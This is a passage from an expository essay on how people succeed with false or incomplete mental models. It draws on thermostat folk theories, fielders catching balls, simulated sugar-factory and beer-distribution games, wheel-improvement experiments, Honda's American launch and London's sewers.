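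He acknowledged that his evidence for how common the theory is was limited. Of the 12 Michigan residents he interviewed in depth, two held the full theory and at least three more held part of it. He also cited two other studies. In Wales, interviewers asked the residents of 38 houses whether turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house sooner, and 62% said it would. Among 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the thermostat up past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

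Kempton argued that the valve theory nevertheless leads to sensible behaviour in several situations:

- On a very cold day, a believer turns the dial up, because more heat is escaping. Someone who trusts the thermostat to hold the temperature sees no need to. But in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder in such weather, so turning it up is right.
- Coming into a cold house, a believer sets the dial high and lowers it later. The air does not reach the desired temperature any sooner. However, the walls, furniture and the person's own clothes are still cold when it does, so a spell of warmer air makes her comfortable earlier.
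- A believer expects a lower setting to burn less fuel, as a lower flame on a stove does. This is true, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. It gives her a reason to turn the heating down at night.

The husband of one of his informants understood the thermostat correctly but was wrong about whether turning the heat down at night saves energy. He maintained that reheating the house and everything in it each morning would use up whatever they had saved. The saving depends on how a house loses heat, and he had no model of that.

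The comparison makes the correct theory look a little worse than it is. Someone who holds it can still choose a higher setting for half an hour when they feel cold. And someone who holds the valve theory could still misjudge night-time savings by supposing that the furnace must run "faster" in the morning to catch up. Kempton's examples show that a false theory can lead to the right action more directly than a true but incomplete one, but not that it usually does.

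People who hold this theory waste heat when they forget to turn the dial back down. Suppose someone wants 20°C and sets the dial to 28°C. The house reaches 20°C no sooner than it would have otherwise, and if she isn't there to turn the dial down, it keeps heating to 28°C. People also waste effort if they believe they have to balance incoming heat against losses by hand, because they keep adjusting the dial. Kempton thought that converting everyone to the correct theory might still do more harm than good, because lower settings at night saved far more fuel than forgetfulness wasted. He estimated that changes in thermostat use since the 1973 oil embargo were worth roughly $5 billion a year to US households.

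People don't easily give up the theory when they meet evidence against it. Bill, the informant who compared the dial to a gas pedal, had heard his parents' furnace going on and off by itself at night. During the interview, he decided that theirs must be a more sophisticated device. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people complained to Kempton that they had repeatedly failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory.

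The weakest part of the study is the link between belief and behaviour. Kempton's interviews came from Michigan and his thermostat records from New Jersey, so he had no household with both. Later British work has only partly filled the gap. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* again found distinct and inaccurate models of home heating. Some descriptions matched Kempton's feedback theory (the correct one, in which the thermostat responds to the room's temperature), but the other categories fitted less clearly. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used twelve months of radiator settings from 47 flats. In 24.5% of the flats, the residents hardly ever touched the controls, so it makes little difference which theory they hold.

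### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

A fielder in cricket or baseball seems to face a hard prediction problem. He has to start running the right way within about a second of the ball leaving the bat, when he has seen only the first part of its flight and can judge its speed and angle only roughly.

McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers: a professional footballer, a cricketer who had played professionally and four keen amateurs. Each stood about 45 metres from a bowling machine that fired around 50 balls towards him. The speed varied at random, so a ball could land up to ten metres in front of or behind him. McLeod and Dienes measured his position from the film and calculated the ball's position throughout its flight.

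Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. If the ball is at height y above his eyes and at horizontal distance x from him, then

tan α = y / x

The fielders ran at whatever speed kept tan α increasing at a steady rate. If tan α began to increase more slowly, the ball was going to drop in front of the fielder, and he ran forward faster (or backward more slowly). If it began to increase more quickly, the ball was going to go over his head, and he did the reverse. In a sample of 42 successful catches, the acceleration of tan α differed reliably from a constant zero in only three.

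This works because a positive quantity that rises steadily for a few seconds is still positive and finite at the end. When the ball comes down to eye level, y is zero. Since x = y / tan α, x is also zero, so the ball and the fielder are in the same place. He doesn't need to know where that place is or when he will get there.

Two observations suggest that the fielders ran without knowing where the ball would land. Unless the catch was within a metre or two, they were still moving when they took it, though someone who knew the landing point could have gone there and waited. When McLeod and Dienes raised the machine's angle so that the ball took about four seconds instead of three to cover a similar distance, a fielder used the extra second to run more slowly. The researchers acknowledged that fielders might know the landing point and ignore it, but that looks unlikely, since even skilled baseball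 players are poor at predicting where a ball will land.

Fielders who follow the rule also avoid an error that would ruin an explicit calculation. In school physics, a thrown ball follows a parabola because air resistance is left out. One of the high balls travelled 36 metres, but a parabola would have carried it about 46. A fielder 45 metres away who relied on the parabola would have stayed roughly where he was, and the ball would have landed nine metres in front of him.

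He does need a correct grasp of how his running changes the view. He is like the driver who keeps to her lane by correcting what she sees, and he would have the same trouble she did if he got the direction wrong. McLeod and Dienes suggest that children could learn the connection by standing still and watching balls land short of them or fly over their heads.

This skill only gets the fielder to within arm's reach of the ball, and McLeod, Reed and Dienes note that he uses a different strategy to move his hands to it. Researchers also disagree about how he runs to a ball hit to one side. Live Science's *How Do Baseball Outfielders Know Where to Run to Make a Catch?* describes a rival account, the "linear optical trajectory" theory, in which he runs so that the ball appears to follow a straight line. Under either account, he relies on what he sees and doesn't calculate where the ball will land.

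The rule also doesn't separate possible catches from hopeless ones. One fielder was slow to start after a ball that was dropping six metres behind him. He accelerated the whole way, as the rule requires, but the ball passed just beyond his outstretched hand. A captain placing his fielders before the ball is bowled can't use the rule and has to predict where balls are likely to go.

### What the errors mean

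People may handle objects well but describe them badly because their descriptions don't draw on the knowledge they act on. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. To judge whether a stack of dishes will topple, a person forms a rough picture of where each dish is, imagines what happens next a few times with slight variations, and sees how often the stack falls. The simulation is approximate and includes uncertainty about anything the person cannot see.

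Battaglia and his colleagues report that this one model fits people's judgments in five tasks and also reproduces several of their illusions and biases. On this view, asking someone to draw a ball leaving a tube tests the wrong faculty. Kaiser's finding that adults judge better when they see movement supports this view, but Hecht and Bertamini's results with animations are hard to reconcile with it. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* proposes, as a compromise, that people have several systems of physical knowledge, some more accurate than others, and that the task determines which one they use.

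Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found an error that is harder to explain away, because their participants watched videos of the physical scenes. Some judged how likely one event was, and others judged how likely it was that that event and another would both happen. The second probability can never be higher than the first, yet participants consistently rated it higher, first in an experiment with 60 people and then in one with 180 that ruled out several alternative explanations.

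Ordinary simulation shouldn't produce this. If a person imagines a scene twenty times and the ball hits the block in eight of the runs, it can both hit the block and knock it over in at most eight. Random variation between sets of runs could sometimes make the two events together more frequent than the hit alone, but it would make them less frequent at least as often. *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, a follow-up by the same group, sets out three commitments that any simulation theory has to make and challenges the theory on that basis.

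Bass et al. (2022) defended a weaker version of the simulation theory. They suggest that people save effort by simulating only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. For example, if a vase is on a shelf above a cat, a person asked whether the vase will fall may leave the cat out and see no reason why it should. Asked whether the cat will jump up and the vase will fall, she includes the cat and finds a way for it to happen. They report that such a model accounts for the conjunction error. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new set-ups but not in others, so it remains unclear how widespread the error is.

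The answer affects how strongly these experiments count against version A, the claim that a planner's model must be accurate throughout. If Battaglia's side is right, a person who stacks dishes while holding a medieval theory of motion relies on a fairly accurate model and only talks about a false one. She would then be a poor example of success with an inaccurate model. The thermostat users would be better examples, because they have nothing more accurate to fall back on when they set the dial. The fielders are somewhere in between, because they need accuracy about only one relationship.

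Ludwin-Peery's result bears more on version C, which requires a coherent model. The participants gave incompatible answers about the same kind of scene, yet presumably none of them has much trouble handling dishes. Ordinary physical competence therefore can't require coherence in every judgment a person can report. The result doesn't show whether the knowledge people act on is also incoherent. If Bass is right, the contradiction comes from leaving different things out on different occasions, and a participant might stop leaving them out if her own vase were involved.

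### Short tasks and slow lessons

All of these tasks are short. A catch takes three or four seconds and warming a house takes a few hours. Someone who cycles to work and back for thirty years makes around 14,000 journeys, but a wobble on one does not affect the next. These tasks therefore never require people to rely on their false theory of the chain or the ball for a sequence of steps in which each depends on the last.

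Only the case of the husband who would not turn the heating down at night offers a lesson about longer periods. If he had been wrong about which way to turn the dial, he would have felt it within the hour. His actual mistake showed up only in the fuel bill, where the weather and the family's other uses of the furnace obscured it, so he could go on being wrong for years. Experiments on simulated factories and firms are closer to long-range planning, because the effects of each decision are delayed and change the situation in which people make the next one.

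## Experiments on running systems that people misunderstand

In these experiments, people run a simulated system or improve a real device over many rounds, so the result of one decision affects the next. In most of the experiments, the researchers also measure how well people understand the system or device.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people controlling small computer-simulated systems, including a sugar factory. In each round, the player chose how many workers to employ and saw how much sugar the factory made. The aim was to bring output to 9,000 tons and hold it there. With output P in thousands of tons and the workforce W in hundreds, both between 1 and 12, the factory followed a rule that the players did not know:

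new P = 2W − old P + (−1, 0 or 1 at random)

Because of the minus sign, the factory behaves unlike a real one. Without the random part, a player who employs 900 workers after an output of 6,000 tons, expecting 9,000, gets 12,000. If he keeps all 900, he gets 6,000 the next time, then 12,000 again. To reach 9,000, he has to set the number of workers, in hundreds, halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. After an output of 7,000 tons, for example, he needs 800 workers.

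Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it afterwards. People who received verbal instruction answered more questions correctly but controlled the system no better, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they played. The best controllers tended to do worse on the questions.

Some psychologists concluded that people learn in two separate ways, one of which produces skills they can't put into words. In a later review, Dienes and Berry (1997) say that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to freely describe how to make the decisions.

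Critics offered the simpler explanation that players remember past cases. The factory has only twelve possible levels of output, so a player who remembers one good choice for each has a complete policy without knowing the rule behind it. If hiring 800 workers worked when output was 7,000 tons, he hires 800 the next time output is 7,000 tons. Such a player should do well in situations he has met before and badly in new ones, whereas someone who had unconsciously learned the rule should do well in both.

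Good players also see less of how the factory behaves. Someone who keeps output close to 9,000 tons never finds out what 300 workers would produce after a round of 2,000 tons. A poor player sees output across the whole range and can answer more questions about it. Two later experiments supported this account. The better controllers had seen fewer different transitions between states, and people who had seen more transitions answered more questions correctly.

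It is also hard to establish what a player knows but can't say. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses the difficulties of testing for explicit knowledge, then examines whether players can pass on what they learned in the factory. That seems a fairer test than a questionnaire, since players might give useful advice even if they can't answer the experimenter's questions.

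If the critics are right, successful players have an incomplete model that is accurate for the few situations they keep the factory in. This is evidence against version A, the claim that a planner needs a model that is accurate throughout. But these players succeed with partial knowledge, so their success is little evidence about whether people can succeed with false beliefs.

### The beer game

Players of the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, do far worse. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, final version 1989) explains why. Four people play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next firm up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Holding a case in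 stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar a week. The players may not discuss their decisions, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

The public buys four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 onwards. Nothing else ever disturbs the system.

Sterman analysed 11 of 48 games after discarding those with serious bookkeeping errors. He notes that this selection slightly favoured better players. Even so, the average team's costs were $2,028. He calculated that a simple ordering rule, using only the information the players had, would have reduced that to $204. The lowest possible cost may be below $204, but the game is too complicated for anyone to calculate it.

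The teams' orders and stocks swung widely. Typically each firm in turn ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then received far more than it needed. Customers' weekly orders had risen by only four cases, but the factory's rose by an average of 28, to a peak of 32.

Sterman found that he could describe most players' orders with a formula:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − β·SL)

or zero if the result is negative. S is the player's stock, which counts as negative if he owes beer, and SL is the supply line, the beer he has ordered but not yet received. S′ is the level he is aiming for. Each week he orders a fraction α of the shortfall, and β is the fraction of the supply line he takes into account. The formula explained 71% of the variation in orders on average. The average β was 0.34, so players behaved as if about two-thirds of the beer on its way to them did not exist. Only five of the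 44 took account of more than two-thirds of it.

Suppose a player is 20 cases short, orders 65% of the shortage each week (α = 0.65), and will receive nothing for three weeks. If he ignores the supply line, he orders 13 extra cases in the first week. His stock doesn't change, so he orders another 13 in each of the next two weeks, for a total of 39. If he counts the cases already on order, he orders 13, then about 5, then about 2, for a total of about 20. Sterman compares a player who ignores the supply line to a diner who is still hungry and orders another meal every time the waiter passes.

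One factory manager in the experiment did almost exactly this, with an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. When his distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, he raised his own from 4 to 50, and his stock later reached 69 cases that he could not get rid of. A manager on another team faced a worse shock when his distributor's orders reached 50, but he counted all of the supply line and raised his own orders by less than his distributor had.

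After the game, the players sketched what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a large wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. They blamed their losses on fickle customers, and some refused to believe the true figures. Many said they would have done well with better forecasts.

This theory was false, but correcting it does not solve the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a similar game in which everyone knew the distribution of customer demand. Orders still swung more widely the further a firm was from the customer, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. So the belief that players mentioned most often probably did little of the damage during the game. Sterman suggests that it may do more over a longer period, because people who blame the customers have no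 reason to examine their own ordering.

The players' inconsistency added comparatively little to their costs. When Sterman replaced the players with the formulas he had fitted to them, which made the same mistakes consistently, costs fell by about 5%. Using the best values in the formula would have cut costs by 90%. This comparison is only a rough guide to version C, that a planner needs at least a coherent model, because a player's orders can be erratic even if his beliefs are not. But it does suggest that a stable false model can add much more to costs than erratic ordering does.

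The result better supports version B, in which accuracy matters only at the bottleneck steps. The $204 rule is the players' own formula with α and β both set to 1. A team can follow it without understanding the customers or the whole chain, but every member has to remember the beer on order. Every order depends on accounting for that beer, and people who did so incorrectly incurred extra costs again and again.

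Players in the game are hurried and can't talk to one another, but Sterman had found the same mistakes in an earlier experiment in which one person made the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with perfect information and no time limit. He doesn't think that managers in real firms forget what they have ordered. He suspects that the same mistake occurs across whole industries, such as commercial construction, where each firm knows its own projects but not its competitors'.

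### A town and a business

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues gave people a much larger system to run, a simulated town called Lohhausen. Each of the 48 participants was mayor for ten simulated years, with nearly dictatorial powers over things like housing, taxes and the town's watch factory. Some left the town prosperous and others ruined it. Intelligence test scores did not predict who would do well. The successful mayors made more decisions and more often checked whether their ideas about the town were right, while the unsuccessful ones tended to assume an idea was true once they had thought of it.

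That difference suggests that how a mayor dealt with possible errors mattered, as well as how accurate he was at the start. The evidence is weaker than that from the beer game, because mayors chose for themselves whether to test their ideas, and a mayor whose town is falling apart has less time for testing.

Gary and Wood (2005), in *Mental Models, Decision Making, and Performance in Complex Tasks*, pointed out that earlier studies had used poor mental models to explain poor performance after the event without testing the connection. That explanation is circular if the main evidence that someone has a bad model is that they did badly. Gary and Wood therefore measured people's models as well as their results. Participants managed a product over its life cycle in a simulation with two levels of complexity.

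Gary and Wood report in *Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity* (2011) that people with more accurate mental models used better decision rules and performed better. They also found that accurate knowledge of the key principles was enough for superior performance, even without accurate knowledge of the entire business environment.

This is probably the most direct support for version B from human experiments, because it separates accuracy about the whole system from accuracy about the part that matters. It also suggests that the sugar factory is a special case, since people could do well there by recalling what had worked, without knowing any principle.

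The result has two limitations. The researchers knew the key principles because the simulation had a known structure, whereas a real manager has to work out which of her beliefs are important. They also measured people's models instead of assigning them, so part of the connection could exist because success taught people how the business works. Both problems are worse in surveys of real managers, which have neither a known structure nor random assignment.

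### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In the experiments described so far, each person had to rely on their own model. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that tested whether a series of people could improve a device without any of them understanding it.

The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of twelve positions, for a total of 20,736 arrangements. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and a centre of mass that starts high and towards the downhill side gives it a push at the start. These partly conflict, because moving a weight outwards for a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

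The participants, French university students, worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels, along with their speeds. Each then took a test of understanding. For each of ten pairs of wheels, they had to say which wheel would be faster or that there would be no difference.

In the 14 chains where people passed on only their wheels and speeds, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. That increase was roughly 70% of the gap between the first person's average and the maximum possible speed of about 154. The average score for understanding was 4.60 out of ten at the start of the chains and 4.47 at the end. Guessing would give 3.3.

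Derex and his colleagues ran another 14 chains in which each person could also write the next person a short theory of what made the wheel go faster. The wheels in these chains improved at a similar rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 passed on, 15 were only about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 were only about the centre of mass, 6 covered both, and 18 were irrelevant.

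People who inherited a correct theory about only one of the two principles mostly built wheels that fitted it. Those with the theory about the axle tended to build compact, balanced wheels, so they seldom saw how well an unbalanced one could perform. They then did better than people who had inherited no theory on test questions about that principle, but worse on questions about the other. People with the centre-of-mass theory showed the reverse pattern. With only two principles involved, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Derex and his colleagues suspect that this would not happen in a device with many parts, where learning about one principle would rarely make up for ignoring all the others.

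The theories did harm in a different way from the players' false beliefs in the beer game. A theory about the axle is true but incomplete, and it leads to decent wheels. But a person who trusts it stops trying the wheels that would reveal what the theory leaves out.

### Did the wheel-builders really understand nothing?

A research group in Lyon thought the test of understanding was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's own account of the dispute, explains that "no difference" was never the right answer. Participants who expected the three answers to come up equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and been wrong each time. Someone who did this would score below seven even if they could always tell which wheel was faster. This flaw could have made a real improvement look smaller, but it is less clear that it could have hidden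 one completely.

For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. They found that understanding did rise along the chains as the wheels got faster. They attribute the improvement partly to technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects, often without words, and to apply what one has learned to a new case. On this view, people work out roughly why a predecessor's wheel was good and use that to make a better one.

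A later experiment from this line of research, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier work. This separates the two accounts more sharply, because people can reconstruct the missing information by reasoning about the device but not by copying blindly.

A third team repeated the experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg and again found that the wheels got faster (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). Participants' scores on the comparison test were unrelated to the speed of their wheels. But when the researchers graded participants' written theories, they found strong evidence that those who built faster wheels also wrote better theories. They concluded that the comparison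 test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels, while the test required them to analyse and compare wheels that someone else had built.

This is a reasonable objection, but a theory's grade may not reflect its writer's understanding. Each person after the first had read the previous person's theory, and could get a high mark by copying a good one without understanding it or the wheel.

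The dispute matters less for the present question than it might seem, because nobody in it claims that people moved the weights at random. In both of Derex's treatments, most wheels had their centre of mass either at the axle or in the part of the wheel that gives a better start. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding does not mean no understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random".

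A chain had only 25 attempts, enough to try about one in 800 possible arrangements. Its members therefore probably needed sensible hunches or a problem with many good solutions. They may have had both, since the first person's final wheel was already fairly fast on average. In Derex and his colleagues' experiment, no one made all 25 attempts alone. The experiment therefore shows that a chain can improve a wheel without better scores on the test, but not that a chain is necessary.

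A false explanation can survive in such a process for a long time. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes hypothetical archers who use hawk feathers on their arrows because hawks fly fast. The arrows do fly well, but because the feathers tend to form a spiral. As long as hawks are common, the mistake does no harm. If hawks become scarce, an archer who knows about the spiral can twist turkey feathers into the same shape, while one who believes the hawk's speed matters will probably look for another fast bird.

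### Delay, visible results and repeated tries

The most obvious difference between the sugar factory and the beer game is delay. In the sugar factory, the player sees the result of each choice before making the next. In the beer game, a correct order appears to do nothing for several weeks, so a player who judges only by what he sees will order again. Like the driver who sees her position one step late, he has to make smaller corrections or account for the orders that haven't arrived yet.

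Sterman gives an everyday example of a mistake caused by delay. People overcook food on an electric hob because the coils stay hot after they turn off the power. The same cook may have no trouble with gas, where the heat stops almost at once. Her knowledge of cooking hasn't changed, but only the electric hob requires her to remember heat that she has already "ordered".

It also matters whether people can see which action produced which result. The wheel-builder changes the weights and gets back a speed that depends on little else. A wholesaler's stock in week 20 reflects several of his own past orders, the retailer's orders and the distributor's shortages. Most players inferred from such results a wave of customer demand that had never existed. More experience of that kind could have strengthened their false theory.

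Repeated attempts help only if a bad attempt doesn't harm the next one. Each wheel starts from the top of the track, however badly the last one rolled, and a builder can return to an earlier design. In the beer game, an order for 50 cases can't be taken back. The swings lasted about 21 weeks on average and play stopped after about 36, so players saw fewer than two full cycles. A person who gets 25 separate attempts can succeed with a much less accurate model than a person who gets fewer than two, each affected by earlier decisions.

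The experiments compared here also differ in other ways, such as the number of players and what they were allowed to know. None of them varies only the delay, so they can't show how much of the damage comes from delay and how much from muddled results or the lack of a fresh start.

Most long-range goals resemble the beer game more than the wheel experiment. A founder usually waits months or years to learn whether a decision was right, and by then has made many others. But a trade as a whole may be more like the wheel experiment, because many people try different things and newcomers can copy whatever seems to have worked. Someone who met only the fifth person in one of Derex's chains would see her produce an excellent wheel within five attempts, and might ask how she did it. She would probably have an explanation, but it would probably be incomplete or wrong.

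## Case histories of firms and public works

The builders of London's sewers, the first theorist of the steam engine, and Honda all succeeded despite holding a mistaken central belief. But a mistaken belief led the British navy to ruin a remedy for scurvy that it already had.

### Honda in America

In June 1959 the Honda Motor Company, one of Japan's leading motorcycle makers, opened a sales office in Los Angeles. By 1974 it had 43% of the American market, and the British share had fallen from 11% to 1% in six years. The British government hired the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to explain what had happened.

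BCG's explanation, published in 1975, was that Japanese firms had built so many small motorcycles for their home market in the 1950s that each one became cheap to produce. They used that advantage to enter foreign markets with small machines, then moved up to larger ones. Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan?*, points out that the consultants had no figures for Honda's costs and inferred them from falling prices. They also gave only two short passages to Honda's arrival in America. A Harvard teaching case based on their work added much more detail and made the events look like a clear, logical plan.

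In 1984 the management scholar Richard Pascale published a very different account, based on interviews with the executives who had gone to Los Angeles. Kihachiro Kawashima, who ran Honda's American company, told him they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". According to Honda's company history, Kawashima had advised starting in South-East Asia, but Takeo Fujisawa, the firm's chief strategist, overruled him, arguing that a product that succeeded in America would succeed anywhere. The Japanese finance ministry then let the firm take only $250,000 of the $1 million it wanted out of Japan, and only half of that in cash.

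Honda's managers were wrong about which motorcycles Americans would buy. Most motorcycles on the American market had engines of at least 500 cc, so the managers put their hopes in their own larger models, of 250 cc and up. They expected little from the 50 cc Super Cub, which was selling very well in Japan. Honda's *Cub Stories* quotes an internal report that "nobody expected small bikes to sell well in such a large country". But they had divided their first stock equally among four models, so a quarter of it was Super Cubs.

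By the end of 1959 Honda had sold about 170 motorcycles, against a target of 1,000 a month. Then the larger models began to break down, and more than 150 engines seized. Kay (2004) explains in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success* that Americans rode them harder than anyone could in Japan. Kawashima recalled the faulty models and shipped them back to Japan, which left him with little to sell except the Super Cub.

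Honda's staff had been riding Super Cubs around Los Angeles, and passers-by had shown an interest. Honda began to sell them through sporting-goods and camping shops as well as motorcycle dealers. Monthly sales passed 1,000 in May 1961. In 1965 the firm sold 227,600 motorcycles in America, according to *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016). Honda had also misjudged how Americans would use the Super Cub. In Japan it was everyday transport, but Americans took it on hunting and fishing trips or gave it to teenagers for Christmas.

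Pascale's account became the standard evidence for the view that good strategy comes from learning rather than planning. Henry Mintzberg, the best-known defender of that view, wrote that Honda's managers made "almost every conceivable mistake" before the market corrected them. Kay comments that "only the naive will believe either account", and later research gives him some support.

Mair argues that Honda had less to learn than Pascale implied. It had already sold small machines in Japan through bicycle shops, bypassing the regular dealers, so its managers were surprised by how much America resembled Japan. According to an earlier history of the firm that Mair also cites, Fujisawa had meant the Super Cub to be an important product for the American market from the start.

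Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron found a decision that neither account explains. In the spring of 1960, when sales were poor, the department store Montgomery Ward offered to take 650 Super Cubs a year. That was about half of what Honda sold in America in all of 1960, yet Kawashima refused. Headquarters had not told him to refuse, and a mere opportunist would have accepted. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron suggest he was copying Fujisawa, who in Japan had dropped a large and profitable buyer of Honda's engines because Honda had to keep adjusting its production to the buyer's plans.

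Their evidence includes an interview with the last survivor of the original team, more than fifty years after the event, and memories of this story conflict. For example, Pascale was told that Kawashima preferred a rival to the campaign behind Honda's most famous slogan, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", until his head of sales persuaded him otherwise. In Honda's own history, Kawashima knew at once that the slogan would work.

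On any of these accounts, Honda misjudged demand but knew how to make a light, powerful engine cheaply and how to build a dealer network without depending on a few powerful middlemen. In 1960 it opened a factory designed to mass-produce the Super Cub. The mistaken forecast didn't stop Honda, because the right machine was already in the warehouse and the wrong ones failed within a year. Kawashima had so little cash that the same mistake might have ended the venture if he had brought only large machines. We can't tell from one success how many exporters made a similar mistake and withdrew, or whether ignorance of the difficulties helps, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued.

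Later events make it harder to call Honda's original belief simply false, because it was wrong about 1960 but roughly right about 1970. In 1966 Honda's American sales fell from about 20,000 a month to 8,000, and at worst to 2,000, leaving the company with 300,000 unsold machines. Fujisawa blamed complacency, since nobody had updated the Super Cub's design. Mair notes that when sales recovered in the late 1960s, the growth came from larger motorcycles, which Honda had originally expected to sell.

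Management writers who like Pascale's account often also tell a story about soldiers lost in the snow in the Alps, who use a map to find their way back to camp and then discover that it shows the Pyrenees. The organisational theorist Karl Weick made the story famous, and concluded that when people are lost almost any plan may do, because it gets them moving and looking around. In 2006 Thomas Basbøll and Henrik Graham traced his wording to a poem by Miroslav Holub, who got the story from the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi. Nobody has shown that it happened, so it isn't evidence of anything.

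### Sewers built to remove a smell

Most Victorian doctors believed that disease came from breathing air fouled by rotting matter such as sewage or corpses, a view known as the miasma theory. *Death and miasma in Victorian London* (Halliday, 2001) quotes a professor who claimed in 1844 that butchers' wives grew fat by inhaling the smell of beef. The theory was wrong about cholera, the disease that Londoners feared most. People catch cholera by swallowing a bacterium, usually in water contaminated with an infected person's faeces.

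In the late 1840s London's sewer commissioners acted on the theory and did harm. To get the smell away from houses, they had cesspools emptied into sewers that ran to the Thames, where several water companies still drew drinking water. The transfer continued for years. In *Is the Thames Pernicious?*, a medical report on the summer of 1857, Barnes observed that the waste of many thousands of people had moved from cesspools to the river in the previous eighteen months.

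The physician John Snow had already found strong evidence that the water was to blame. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* he compared the customers of two companies over four weeks of the 1854 epidemic. Cholera killed 107 in every 100,000 customers of the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, which supplied impure river water. It killed 8 in every 100,000 customers of the Lambeth Company, which had moved its intake upstream. Most doctors and officials went on blaming the air.

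In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament could use its committee rooms only with deodorisers. People of all classes predicted cholera and fever, according to *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*. The epidemic didn't come, which should have counted against the theory that the stench caused disease. Parliament still funded a scheme by Joseph Bazalgette, chief engineer of the Metropolitan Board of Works. He built large sewers from west to east on both sides of the river. They caught sewage from the older sewers before it reached the Thames and carried it to outfalls well downstream of the city, which discharged on the outgoing tide.

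Bazalgette's scheme worked because the smell and the bacterium both came from sewage, which his sewers carried away. A believer in miasma could have tried to remove only the smell. If Parliament had bought enough deodoriser for the whole river, the air would have improved but the water would have remained just as deadly. Some people used the theory to argue against the sewers. *Sewers and Their Evils*, an 1865 article, raised the fear that sewage would rot on its long journey and turn the whole system into an enormous cesspool, giving off vapours at people's doors.

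A partly correct view could have led to a worse decision than the false belief that the smell of sewage caused disease. Barnes complained that the engineers took it as an axiom that sewage in the Thames was harmful, and asked whether millions in taxes were about to be wasted. Someone who realized the smell was harmless, but had not accepted Snow's findings about water, would have had a good reason to leave the sewage in the river.

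By the summer of 1866 most of London was connected to the new system, but the main sewer for the low-lying East End was unfinished. Cholera returned and killed more than 5,000 Londoners, most of them in the east. This looks like an experiment in which Bazalgette's sewers protected the districts that had them, with the East End as the control group.

But the East End's water was also different. An investigator whose recollections appear in *Cholera* suspected the local water company, although its engineer insisted that nothing had changed. On the third day of the search, he found a pump repair recorded in the company's books. A huge pump had broken down, and the company had begun sending out unfiltered water two days before the outbreak. The disease stayed within the area the company supplied.

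Londoners had two defences against cholera by then: sewers that kept sewage out of the rivers, and filters that removed some of what got in. The East End had neither that summer, so we can't use the outbreak to work out how much of the protection elsewhere came from the sewers. It is better evidence against the miasma theory, because people just outside the company's area breathed much the same air as people inside it. William Farr, the government's leading medical statistician, had long favoured an explanation based on air, and this outbreak helped persuade him to accept Snow's.

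Comparing London with other towns doesn't show how much credit the sewers deserve either. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* notes that nobody collected systematic figures on towns' water and sewerage before the 1870s. When Bazalgette died in 1891, British newspapers credited him with saving many lives, as *Causal narratives in public health* recounts. He probably did, since London's last cholera epidemic was in 1866, but cleaner drinking water deserves part of the credit.

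### Carnot's engine and the heat fluid

In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a steam engine could get from a given amount of heat. He relied on the theory that heat is a weightless fluid, caloric, which nothing can create or destroy. He reasoned that caloric produces work as it passes from the hot boiler to the cool condenser, much as water does when it falls through a mill wheel, and that all the caloric leaving the boiler reaches the condenser.

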